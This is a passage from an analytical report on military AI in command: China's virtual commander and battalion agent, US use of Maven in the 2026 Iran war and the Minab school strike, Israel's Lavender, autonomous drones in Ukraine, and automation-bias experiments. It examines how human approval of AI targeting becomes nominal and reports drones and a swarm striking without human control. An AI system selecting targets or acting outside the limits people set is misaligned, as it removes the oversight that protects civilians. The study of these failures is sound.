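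The virtual commander's knowledge store also has a size limit, and once the store is full the program discards some of the contents. This makes sense in a stand-in for a human commander, because the PLA's plans have to work when people with imperfect memories carry them out. It would be a strange feature in a machine meant to win a real war.

### What the researchers claimed and what the newspaper added

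Chen cited a May 2024 paper in a journal called *Common Control & Simulation*. The journal's English title is *Command Control and Simulation*, and the paper by Jia, Ming and Ge is in its February 2025 issue. This is very probably the paper Chen described, because the subject, lead author and college all match. The journal may have put it online before assigning it to an issue.

In their own summary, the researchers define what a virtual commander is for, set out a framework and design three models: one of the commander's thinking, one of the commander's behaviour and one for running both in a simulation. They call the result a feasible solution to the bottleneck and mention no opponents, battles or win rates. It was Chen, not the researchers, who wrote that the program received "unprecedented supreme command authority" in large war games and is "learning and growing fast". EurAsian Times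 wrongly credits the researchers with the principle that the Party commands the gun, which Chen's newspaper article had stated without attributing it to them.

In a simulation, "supreme command authority" means only that nobody pauses the game to overrule the program. CASAWI does attribute to Jia's team a sentence about the highest-level commander holding the ultimate power to decide, but that sentence could also describe the human job that the software has to imitate. According to CASAWI, the team also compared its work with that of the US Army, whose AI serves as a commander's "virtual staff" and only supports decisions. If that is right, Jia's team knew it was giving software a higher role than its American counterparts had publicly done, even if only in a game.

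Readers have some reason to be careful with newspaper accounts of this journal. On January 12, 2024, the South China Morning Post, which also published Chen's report, cited another paper from the journal in reporting that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, which the story named, fell 11.5 percent on the next trading day, cutting the company's market value by about 36 billion Hong Kong dollars. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputed that the paper showed any link between Baidu and the PLA. It also identifies the journal's owner as a research institute of China's state shipbuilding company. A paper in the journal is much better evidence of what defence engineers are working on than of what the army has decided to do.

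### An assistant for battalion commanders

In March 2026 the same journal published research led by Bo Huang of the National University of Defence Technology on an AI agent for the headquarters of a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. According to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), the agent combines large language models with live battlefield data to pick out the reports that matter, connect them and point out what the commander still doesn't know.

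During a beach landing, three messages might report that a company has stopped moving, a fuel truck is late, and engineers have heard vehicles inland. A good staff officer would suspect that the company has run out of fuel just as the enemy is preparing a counterattack, and would notice that nobody has identified the vehicles. The agent should do the same, faster and with hundreds of messages. It is a decision-support system because a human commander still decides what to do about the vehicles.

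Huang's team tested the agent in a simulated amphibious assault against five military experts, who averaged 12 years' service and had researched amphibious warfare. CW Pakistan reports that the agent let the command team act 43 percent faster than before. When simulated jamming disrupted communications, the agent recalled important information with over 90 percent accuracy, which the humans could not match.

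The published accounts differ on what the 43 percent compares. In CW Pakistan's text, a human team makes the decisions and works faster with the agent than without it. In The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, the AI makes the decisions itself, faster than experienced commanders. CW Pakistan's headline gives this second version, which its text doesn't support. It is also unclear whether the time per decision fell by 43 percent, which would cut a ten-minute decision to 5.7 minutes, or the pace rose by 43 percent, which would cut it to about seven.

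Neither account reports that the faster decisions were better, and five experts is a very small group. The 90 percent figure means that if 50 reports were important, the agent found at least 45 of them. It might also have flagged 500 unimportant ones, which would leave a commander hardly better off. Software should be better than people at remembering messages, but judging which message changes the battle is much harder, and a high recall score doesn't show that the agent can do it.

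Probably no battalion relies on the agent yet. *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, a 1001rss feed copy of the South China Morning Post's opening lines, says the PLA is "reportedly" deploying it. According to CW Pakistan, the developers have built it into a command information platform that can support a battalion, while The Defense Post mentions only testing. All the results come from a simulation. On the most cautious reading, Huang's team has a prototype that runs inside military command software.

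An older program from the same university, described in *Algorithm and simulation of automatic recommendation based on information requirements* (Cai, Zhang and Lu, 2024), searches large amounts of data for what a commander has asked to know. Unlike that program, Huang's agent also tells the commander what to ask. If it points to the missing fuel truck but leaves out the vehicles, the commander may never think to ask about the vehicles.

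### What the army has tried to buy

Papers are easy to write, so tenders are better evidence of what the PLA wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published openly in 2023 and 2024. In these documents, a buyer describes what it needs and invites offers. The study covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Lim finds its evidence compelling and describes the PLA as prototyping AI for targeting, cyber operations, submarine tracking and decision support. An earlier Georgetown study, which Stokes cites, examined 343 equipment contracts and found command and control among seven areas of interest.

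A request for proposals shows that a PLA unit wanted a product, but not that a company could make it, that it worked or that officers used it. The requests may therefore exaggerate what is in service. They may also miss the most advanced work, because the PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive projects out of public tenders.

Individual purchase records can reveal little about whether the Chinese military uses AI in command. China:Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes DataExa, a company whose customers include the PLA's ground forces and the Central Military Commission's science and technology body. One procurement document has DataExa supplying a large-model platform to a customer in Changsha, possibly the National University of Defence Technology. The platform's name describes it as a tool for "application training", which suggests teaching more than command.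 In March 2026 DataExa launched MilClaw, a military version of the autonomous AI agent OpenClaw, but the fact that the ground forces are a DataExa customer doesn't mean they bought it.

A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees provides a more direct lead. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to procurement records, the Chinese military looked for servers that could run two commercial models, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, for a command system. The military had also explored using such models on isolated networks to write software and run agents. A "command system" might draft attack plans or only search old documents, and the report also describes uses as mundane as writing medical records. The chairs were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, which gave them a reason to stress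 military uses.

*New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes a PLA exercise in which the Intelligent Precision Strike System, made by the state-owned arms company Norinco, dispatched real drones and used their data to model the battlefield. The system then tracked targets, devised strike plans, passed on firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. Defense One (2025) reports that at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow, Norinco showed the system with nine other products, including a "Smart Digital-Enabled Command and Control System" and a brigade that combines armoured vehicles with drone swarms.

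Of the Chinese systems on public record, Norinco's comes closest to giving orders to a real force. But the company was promoting it at an air show and may have overstated its abilities. The description also doesn't specify whether an officer approved each plan or only switched the system on. If an officer set the task and could stop the system, it was a tool of human command, which would fit Chen's account of PLA practice.

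### What PLA authors hope for and fear

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, covers more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with links to the PLA. Most of the writers' hopes for AI concerned speed, above all in the kill chain. Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote that intelligent systems would make "instant kills" possible. One of the *PLA Daily* articles on kill chains came from the college that built the virtual commander, so the college's interest in AI extends beyond war games.

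The PLA authors also worried about scarce data, weak algorithms and officers who don't understand AI. They wrote little about AI acting outside human control or about escalation. Takagi got nearly the opposite impression from the *PLA Daily*'s theory articles of 2023. More than a third dealt with military AI, and those articles discussed weapons that escape control, unintended first strikes and battles that move too fast for political leaders to follow.

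The studies cover different years and sources, and either difference could explain the contrast. The worry may have faded after 2023. It is at least as likely that theorists writing in a newspaper think about how wars start, while academics writing in technical journals think about how to make a system work. If so, the people closest to building these systems think least about the dangers that a ban on AI command would guard against. Wang and colleagues caution that academic journals may not reflect what the PLA does.

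### Replacing officers or helping them

Other analysts share Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul's view that China's leaders may want AI to make up for officers they don't trust. The American think tank FPRI (2025) describes China as using war-gaming platforms and algorithmic planning to substitute for the combat experience its army lacks. CW Pakistan says PLA officers tend to avoid responsibility for decisions, which would make a machine's recommendation attractive. Wang and colleagues more cautiously list the use of AI to correct commanders' shortcomings as a possibility to watch. The PLA's official position, however, is that AI remains an aid.

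The known systems are compatible with both views. Huang's agent is an aid in that it assists a commander but does not make the decision. It also does the work of a staff officer with many years of experience, so it replaces experience that a young battalion staff may lack. The virtual commander replaces generals in war games, but the stated reason is that generals are too few and too busy to play hundreds of them, which does not suggest distrust.

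The better test is what happens when an officer disagrees with the software. An army that wants an aid lets its officers ignore the advice without explaining why. Leaders who distrust their officers would want the system to record every refusal and report it to their superiors, or would require a superior's permission to depart from its plan. Officers under such rules would still hold command authority and sign the orders. The papers on the virtual commander and the battalion agent don't suggest such a rule, but the military could add one to either system without changing the algorithm.

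A mild version of this is already used in training. *Using AI Well to Strengthen Combat Power* (Zhang Kejin, Li Bingfeng and Mao Zhipeng, 2026), a *PLA Daily* report from a brigade of the Rocket Force, the PLA's missile branch, describes an AI system that analyses exercise data and shows which team reacted slowly and where coordination failed. Instructors used to score this partly by impression. A company commander told the reporters that the system left weaknesses nowhere to hide. Any modern army would find such a tool useful, and so would a leadership that wants to check on its officers.

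### When research becomes a breach

The virtual commander does not break the ban as Chen reported it, because it leads no armed forces, and the Pentagon's rules would permit the same research. Permitted research can still be preparation for real use, and the evidence here is mixed. The program's built-in forgetfulness and adjustable temperament suggest a tool for testing human plans, but a program that turns a simulated situation into orders could do the same with a real one if someone fed it real reports. Huang's agent does read battlefield reports inside command software, but it gives no orders. The two come from different institutions and very different levels of command, so joining them would be a new project, though a conceivable one.

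Simulations could also produce a commander much less like a human. Some of the writers Takagi studied expected AI to learn to fight future wars the way AlphaZero mastered board games, by playing against itself without studying human games. That would take an enormous number of war games without human players, the kind of experiment Jia's team wanted to make possible.

Even if the virtual commander is used only in the laboratory, it can influence real operations. Suppose a plan for a landing depends on a risky night attack. If the users have set the program to be cautious, it calls off the attack in most runs and the plan scores badly, so the generals choose another. They have used their full authority and broken no rule, but the program's temperament setting influenced their choice.

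The Rocket Force exercise shows that orders given in a simulation can move real forces. A human commander in a digital training centre learned of an unidentified aircraft approaching at 1,000 metres, judged it a serious threat and ordered his units to full readiness. As he spoke, real jamming and air-defence teams moved into place at distant positions. He ordered jamming, but the controllers told him it had failed, and the simulated drone kept coming. The brigade's opponent was an "intelligent" enemy force that fires digital munitions, so software was already playing the enemy against real soldiers. A person gave the brigade's orders, but if the virtual commander replaced him, the same link would carry its orders to the troops.

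The table lists the steps from a laboratory to a real force, on the assumption that the ban covers only the command of real units.

| Step | What outsiders might notice | Status under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI commands simulated forces | Technical papers | Allowed |
| AI plays the enemy against real troops | Exercise reports like the Rocket Force brigade's | Allowed, since a human commands the troops |
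| AI drafts orders in a working headquarters | Tenders to connect planning software to live data, and courses for staff who will use it | Allowed, but empty if officers sign without judging |
| AI sends orders to real units in an exercise | Accounts of units moving on an order that no officer released | Breach, even without live ammunition |
| Regulations let AI take over when a commander is dead or cut off | New rules on succession or delegation | The PLA has rewritten the ban |

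The fourth step needs a qualification, because without one every modern army would already be in breach. Air-defence software assigns missiles to launchers and supply software reroutes trucks, often without an officer checking each instruction, but an officer has decided in advance what the software may do and is responsible for the result. Norinco's system may have dispatched its drones under the same arrangement. A breach occurs when the software chooses the objective itself or moves forces outside the limits an officer set, and soldiers must obey it as they would a commander. This is only a reasonable guess at where the PLA would draw the line, because there is no published text to go by.

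An AI agent is more likely to start giving orders in a small unit whose communications are jammed than at the top. Suppose a battalion loses its link to brigade headquarters and its commander is killed. The agent its staff uses may then have the most complete picture of the battle, and the surviving officers may be lieutenants who have never run a battle. Many soldiers would think it common sense to let the agent give orders for twenty minutes, until a more senior officer takes over. An army that wants to keep its ban has to name the human who takes command next beforehand, and make that person practise without the software.

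## How far does AI shape command decisions in forces now at war or on alert?

Armies fighting since 2023 have used software that finds targets, ranks them and suggests how to strike them, as well as drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their operators. No public evidence shows an army at war taking orders from an AI commander. The best-documented system in use is American, and the United States relied on it in its 2026 war against Iran. It does some of the same work for a whole theatre of war that Huang's agent did for one simulated battalion.

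### What Maven takes in and what it proposes

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort drone footage. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs how the system works from public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources, and the number has since grown.

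Image-recognition models scan live video from drones and satellites and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. When the user selects a box, Maven proposes aircraft or launchers that could hit the target and ranks them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to need eight or nine separate systems for this.

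Since late 2024 Maven has also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that commanders can request lists of a certain kind of target, such as radar stations or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. So Maven contributes to every step of a strike except the approval. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* defends American practice by citing the US Army's targeting manual, which leaves final approval to the commander.

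The most quoted measure of Maven's effect comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. A targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But this compares an exercise with a war, and it measures output without counting mistakes. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no comparable evidence for that claim. The published accuracy figures are old and poor. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the system correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time in early tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow, the system's rate fell to 30 percent. It has surely improved since, but neither the Pentagon nor Palantir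 would comment on its performance in Iran when Al-Monitor (2026) asked.

### A thousand targets in a day

Manson's book traces Maven's operational use back to 2019, when American forces used it in the raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the American bombing of Iran in 2025, has said that Central Command built a system able to handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it in 2026. In these remarks, reported in Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Kurilla didn't specify what the software did in the 2025 campaign. Early in 2026 the American military also used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, through a Palantir system not named in news reports.

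The war against Iran began on February 28, 2026, and produced the first figures for a large campaign.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | About 1,000 | 1,000 | Central Command |
| 96 hours, apparently the first four days | 2,000 | 500 | Sworn declaration by Stanley |
| After three weeks | Not given | 300 to 500 | Estimate by CSIS |
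| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 | White House |

Stanley made the declaration in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok had also contributed to work in Maven. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed the document is authentic. It doesn't separate Grok's contribution from that of Claude or the rest of Maven.

Air forces normally prepare the opening strikes of a war in advance, so the many accounts that treat the first day as proof that AI produced 1,000 targets in 24 hours are probably wrong. If Stanley's 96 hours were the first four days, the pace over the remaining 34 days averaged about 324 targets a day. Maven could apparently have proposed far more. According to Manson, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), it could process about 1,000 targets a day before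 it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Aircraft, missiles and human approval therefore limited the campaign more than a shortage of targets did.

None of these figures shows how long anyone studied a target. If one officer at a time had approved every strike, the average would have been about four minutes per target over the 38 days and 86 seconds on the first day. Central Command must have divided the work among many people, and it could have approved much of the first day's list weeks earlier, so the real times may have been much longer, though they may have been shorter for targets that appeared suddenly. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that human approval is enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

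Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended the Pentagon's use of AI to the Senate Armed Services Committee by saying that "we follow the law and humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions." Retired commanders add that the older method also had serious faults. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command until 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information "on the floor" because there were too few analysts to process it. Some of that information would have shown that a target was a mistake.

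### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and other counts range from 150 to 175. At least 123 of the dead were children.

In March, officials told the *New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, not new technology, because the school had once been part of a military base and nobody had updated the intelligence maps. In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account based on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, and the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV relayed its main findings. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database.

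The investigators also blamed overreliance on AI. Some of Central Command's staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. Palantir, which built the software, replied that it was responsible neither for the underlying data nor for identifying flaws in it. The company thought the staff were checking the data. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary.

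AI error alone does not explain this strike. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, gives a much longer list of causes than the headline suggests, including old imagery and cuts to the office that worked on protecting civilians. Other reporting cited by Just Security indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. A headquarters without AI could have bombed the school from the same outdated file, but Maven seems to have given staff a reason not to recheck it.

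By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings, and the United States had not officially accepted responsibility. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that CNN found the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence. A program that compares every target file with recent images could have detected the football pitch, but it could also make staff more confident that the machine has already checked.

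### From single targets to whole plans

Maven is spreading from targeting into the rest of headquarters work. According to Palantir's documents, the system's functions include "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" and a studio where users set up their own AI assistants. In a 2023 demonstration, Palantir used an invented scenario to show what it intended to build. An analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives several courses of action and advances one from the same screen. It isn't clear how many headquarters now work this way.

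The Pentagon wants AI to shape command decisions. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg gave Maven permanent funding and wrote that "AI-enabled decisionmaking" should be the cornerstone of the department's plan for linking its forces. For fiscal 2027 the department requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied decision software in the Army and in joint operations. Its report, *Beyond Targeting*, recommends putting such tools into command centres during real operations, so that officers gain experience and engineers get feedback. Real use would reveal faults that exercises miss, but some commanders would then be relying on unfinished software in a war.

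In June, Tucker (2026) described another tool, built on AI agents, and noted persistent concerns about how much power such agents should have (*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). A commander who gets new options in seconds still chooses among them, but, as in the nuclear example, the software determines which options are on the list.

Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't apply to any of this planning software. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would have ordered the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change".

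### The unpublished targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not released the text. The 2018 edition is still the only public one, and outsiders know about the revision only from Bloomberg's June 25 report and articles that repeat it.

Those articles disagree on the most important point, which is whether the doctrine has already moved people from starting strikes to monitoring them. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) concludes that it has, quoting a passage on "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Russian state news agency Sputnik, also relaying Bloomberg, describes a possible future transition to such systems and says that a human initiates the action under current rules. Sputnik has no reason to make the Pentagon look careful, and its version fits better with Wondrasek's description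 of the passage as an evolution from today's systems. The revision therefore probably prepares for the transition without yet making it.

If AI initiates an attack and a person monitors it, that person is on the loop instead of in the loop, and may have only seconds to object. The reported justification is that the speed of future wars and the progress of rivals may force the United States to use fully autonomous systems. The doctrine also reportedly warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and includes material on reducing harm to civilians. The Joint Staff, which prepares the doctrine, defended the revision as the result of a comprehensive, multiyear study that drew on lessons from many situations. Nobody outside the government can check whether the revision keeps the 2018 edition's limit on mechanistic decisions.

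### The Autonomous Warfare Command

People, not AI, will run the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September. Its name refers to the drones and robots its forces will use. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027.

These plans for a U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command give software no authority over troops. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that troops and engineers can quickly adapt a drone to what the enemy does. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, and its leaders describe the mission as building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed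 service will also set up its own component.

The command could still make the American rule harder to apply as written. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon again when its algorithms or missions change substantially, while the command exists to make such changes quickly. Either the reviews will slow the command down, or the Pentagon will have to narrow them, speed them up or waive them.

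### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations about AI in targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* described the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, a system that recommends buildings to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, had said earlier that year that such a machine raised the number of targets produced in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. In April 2024 the same outlets published the journalist Yuval Abraham's article about Lavender, a system that marks people instead of buildings.

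Abraham's article relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample by hand, found the system right about 90 percent of the time, and then let officers adopt its lists without examining why it had chosen each person. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, often only to confirm that the person was a man. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone listed.

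The army acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It rejected the outlets' figures as "baseless in fact", according to The Cove, and said its systems help human analysts and do not replace them. The army also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it would be lawful.

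Later reporting supports part of the officers' account. In December 2024 the *New York Times*, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that the army had loosened its limits on civilian deaths after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which draws on the organization's research into automated tools in Gaza, warns that civilian protection can gradually weaken when armies accept limited human judgment and treat a probability as a decision.

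But no public inquiry appears to have confirmed the figures of 20 seconds and 10 percent. A researcher interviewed by Responsible Statecraft said that policymakers and the public still needed to press Israel on how its human review works in practice. The officers' general account is credible because they worked inside the system and described the same practice. The figures are less certain, and practice may have differed between units. The army could settle much of the dispute by publishing records of how long its analysts took to review each name and how often they rejected one.

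### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, jamming creates the pressure for autonomy because it often cuts a drone pilot's video link near the target. Onboard guidance software lets the pilot lock the drone on to a vehicle while the link still works. The software then tracks the vehicle's shape in the camera image and steers towards it, so the drone can hit the vehicle even after nobody can see its video or stop it.

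Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, because a person selected the target vehicle. It would become autonomous if it lost that vehicle and chose another. The two attacks look almost identical to an observer, and the pilot, whose screen has gone dark, may not know which one took place.

Bondar and Mande describe automatic target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine. In a typical mission, a commander still decides whether to strike. Commanders also make that decision when Ukrainian forces use Delta, software that combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians on one map. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod.

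Neither side publishes how many attacks its drones complete without a link to the operator, but procurement figures give a rough idea. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced it would deliver 33,000 AI guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of that year under a Pentagon contract. Wondrasek puts Ukraine's use at up to 9,000 drones a day, so the kits would last less than four days at that rate if every drone carried one. Drones that could finish an attack alone therefore seem to have been a small minority in 2025, though other companies sell similar software and the share has probably grown since. The number of kits also doesn't show how often drones lost their link or hit anything.

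The evidence for attacks in which a machine chose the victim is much weaker. Around mid-2024, a small Ukrainian drone swarm near the town of Chasiv Yar reportedly cut its own communications, then found and struck targets without human input. Kyiv has not confirmed the story and denies that it fields such systems, but Ukraine's leaders have not ruled them out in principle. In early 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital affairs, called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step".

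The claim that Russia's V2U drone selects its own targets comes mainly from Ukrainian intelligence, which examined captured drones and has an interest in emphasizing the danger. In Geneva, Russia defends its practice by arguing that existing law is enough.

### Forces on alert

Much less is public about forces on alert than about forces at war. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American combatant command uses Maven. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, is a combatant command, but Bloomberg may not be counting it, because it explains the term as "regional theater" and Strategic Command is not a regional headquarters. Even if Strategic Command does use Maven, it may do so only to follow foreign forces on a map, and nothing public connects the system to a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

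### Practice against each state's own rule

The table compares each practice with what the state itself has promised, which is often less than critics or the law of war would require.

| Practice | The state's own rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maven in the Iran campaign | A commander approves strikes, and staff use appropriate judgment and care | Within the letter; the quality of review is unknown |
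| The Minab strike | The same | Within the letter only, if the reported findings are right |
| Planning tools in US headquarters | The same, with no senior review of the software | Within the rule |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Humans command, and autonomous weapons need senior approval | Within the rule so far |
| Lavender | Analysts examine each target independently | Unknown; in breach if the six officers are right |
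| Ukrainian drones that a pilot has locked on to a target | Kyiv denies fielding fully autonomous weapons | Within the rule |
| The reported swarm near Chasiv Yar | The same | Unknown; would contradict the denial |
| Russia's V2U | Russia chooses its own form of human control | Within the rule, which excludes almost nothing |
| AI in US nuclear forces | Humans decide on nuclear use | Unknown, with no sign of a breach |

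Minab is the hardest American case to classify. A person apparently approved the strike, so it formally followed the rule that commanders decide. But the approval could not work as a safeguard, because the people behind it believed that someone or something else had checked the target. The strike may also have broken the law of war, which requires attackers to take feasible precautions. The UN mission cited grounds to believe that it was a war crime, a question that does not depend on whether AI was involved.

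Lavender is also difficult because any officers who approved names in 20 seconds may have been either breaking the army's rule or following orders. The six officers described superiors telling them that a quick check was enough. If their account is right, the army had in effect changed the rule while still citing the old one in public.

Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that human oversight in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran nominally satisfies the requirement for a human in the loop, while poor incentives, political resistance to accountability, geopolitical pressure, opaque software and automation bias undermine that oversight. Their description fits Minab and, on the officers' account, Lavender. It fits Ukraine less well, because a pilot who locks a drone on to a tank has looked at the tank and chosen it. Outsiders can't tell whether it fits the other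 13,000 or so targets in Iran, because the disastrous failure at Minab doesn't show how often the approval process failed.

Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. Every government covered here says it uses AI only in support, while some American officers say their rivals favor control. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, for example, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. He described a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement, but an autonomous gun is not evidence that any of the four intends to let AI command its forces.

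## Does a person who must approve an AI's advice really decide?

When a rule on military AI requires a person to approve an attack, an officer can comply with one click. If officers mostly approve without checking, then even under a ban on AI command, the software determines the orders and the officers only sign them. If officers usually catch the software's mistakes, people really do make the decision under the same ban.

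Psychologists distinguish two errors that such an officer can make, both of which have led to deaths. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite other evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it is right.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Soldiers were formally in charge of the batteries and could overrule the automated system that tracks aircraft and tells friends from enemies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) trace the accidents partly to failures in that system and add that established practice favoured the automated settings. Because the crews worked in an organization that treated the system's output as the default, better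 training for individual operators would have fixed only part of the problem.

The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite error in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and shot the aircraft down with 290 people on board. A requirement for human approval would not have prevented the shootdown, because the crew made the error.

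### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people follow such advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by a few features of the wings and tail, and practised five times. They then classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, an adviser made a recommendation and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its recommendation was right.

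Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds in which they had the chance. With an AI adviser, the probability of switching was about 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, rose to 25 percent for those who knew a little, and fell to 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence that fades with experience. People who had failed every practice round switched on AI advice more than a quarter of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores.

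Much of the advice was correct, though, so many switches corrected a mistake and weren't necessarily a sign of bias. The fall from 25 to 16 percent shows only that knowledgeable people relied on the AI less.

In a later study, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured errors directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets had an 8.3 percent probability of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2 percent for the survey group. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

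The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser that had undergone extensive testing as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, which would suggest that training did not reduce algorithm aversion. But these figures are probably too high. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds, about the total number of easier rounds with an AI adviser, and the advice was correct in roughly half of those. The cadets would then have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe of people who had scored 77 percent in practice. The count probably includes rounds in which cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. If so, the study provides little evidence about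 aversion. The rates for rejecting wrong advice would also be too low, because they would include rounds in which the participant had made the same mistake as the AI.

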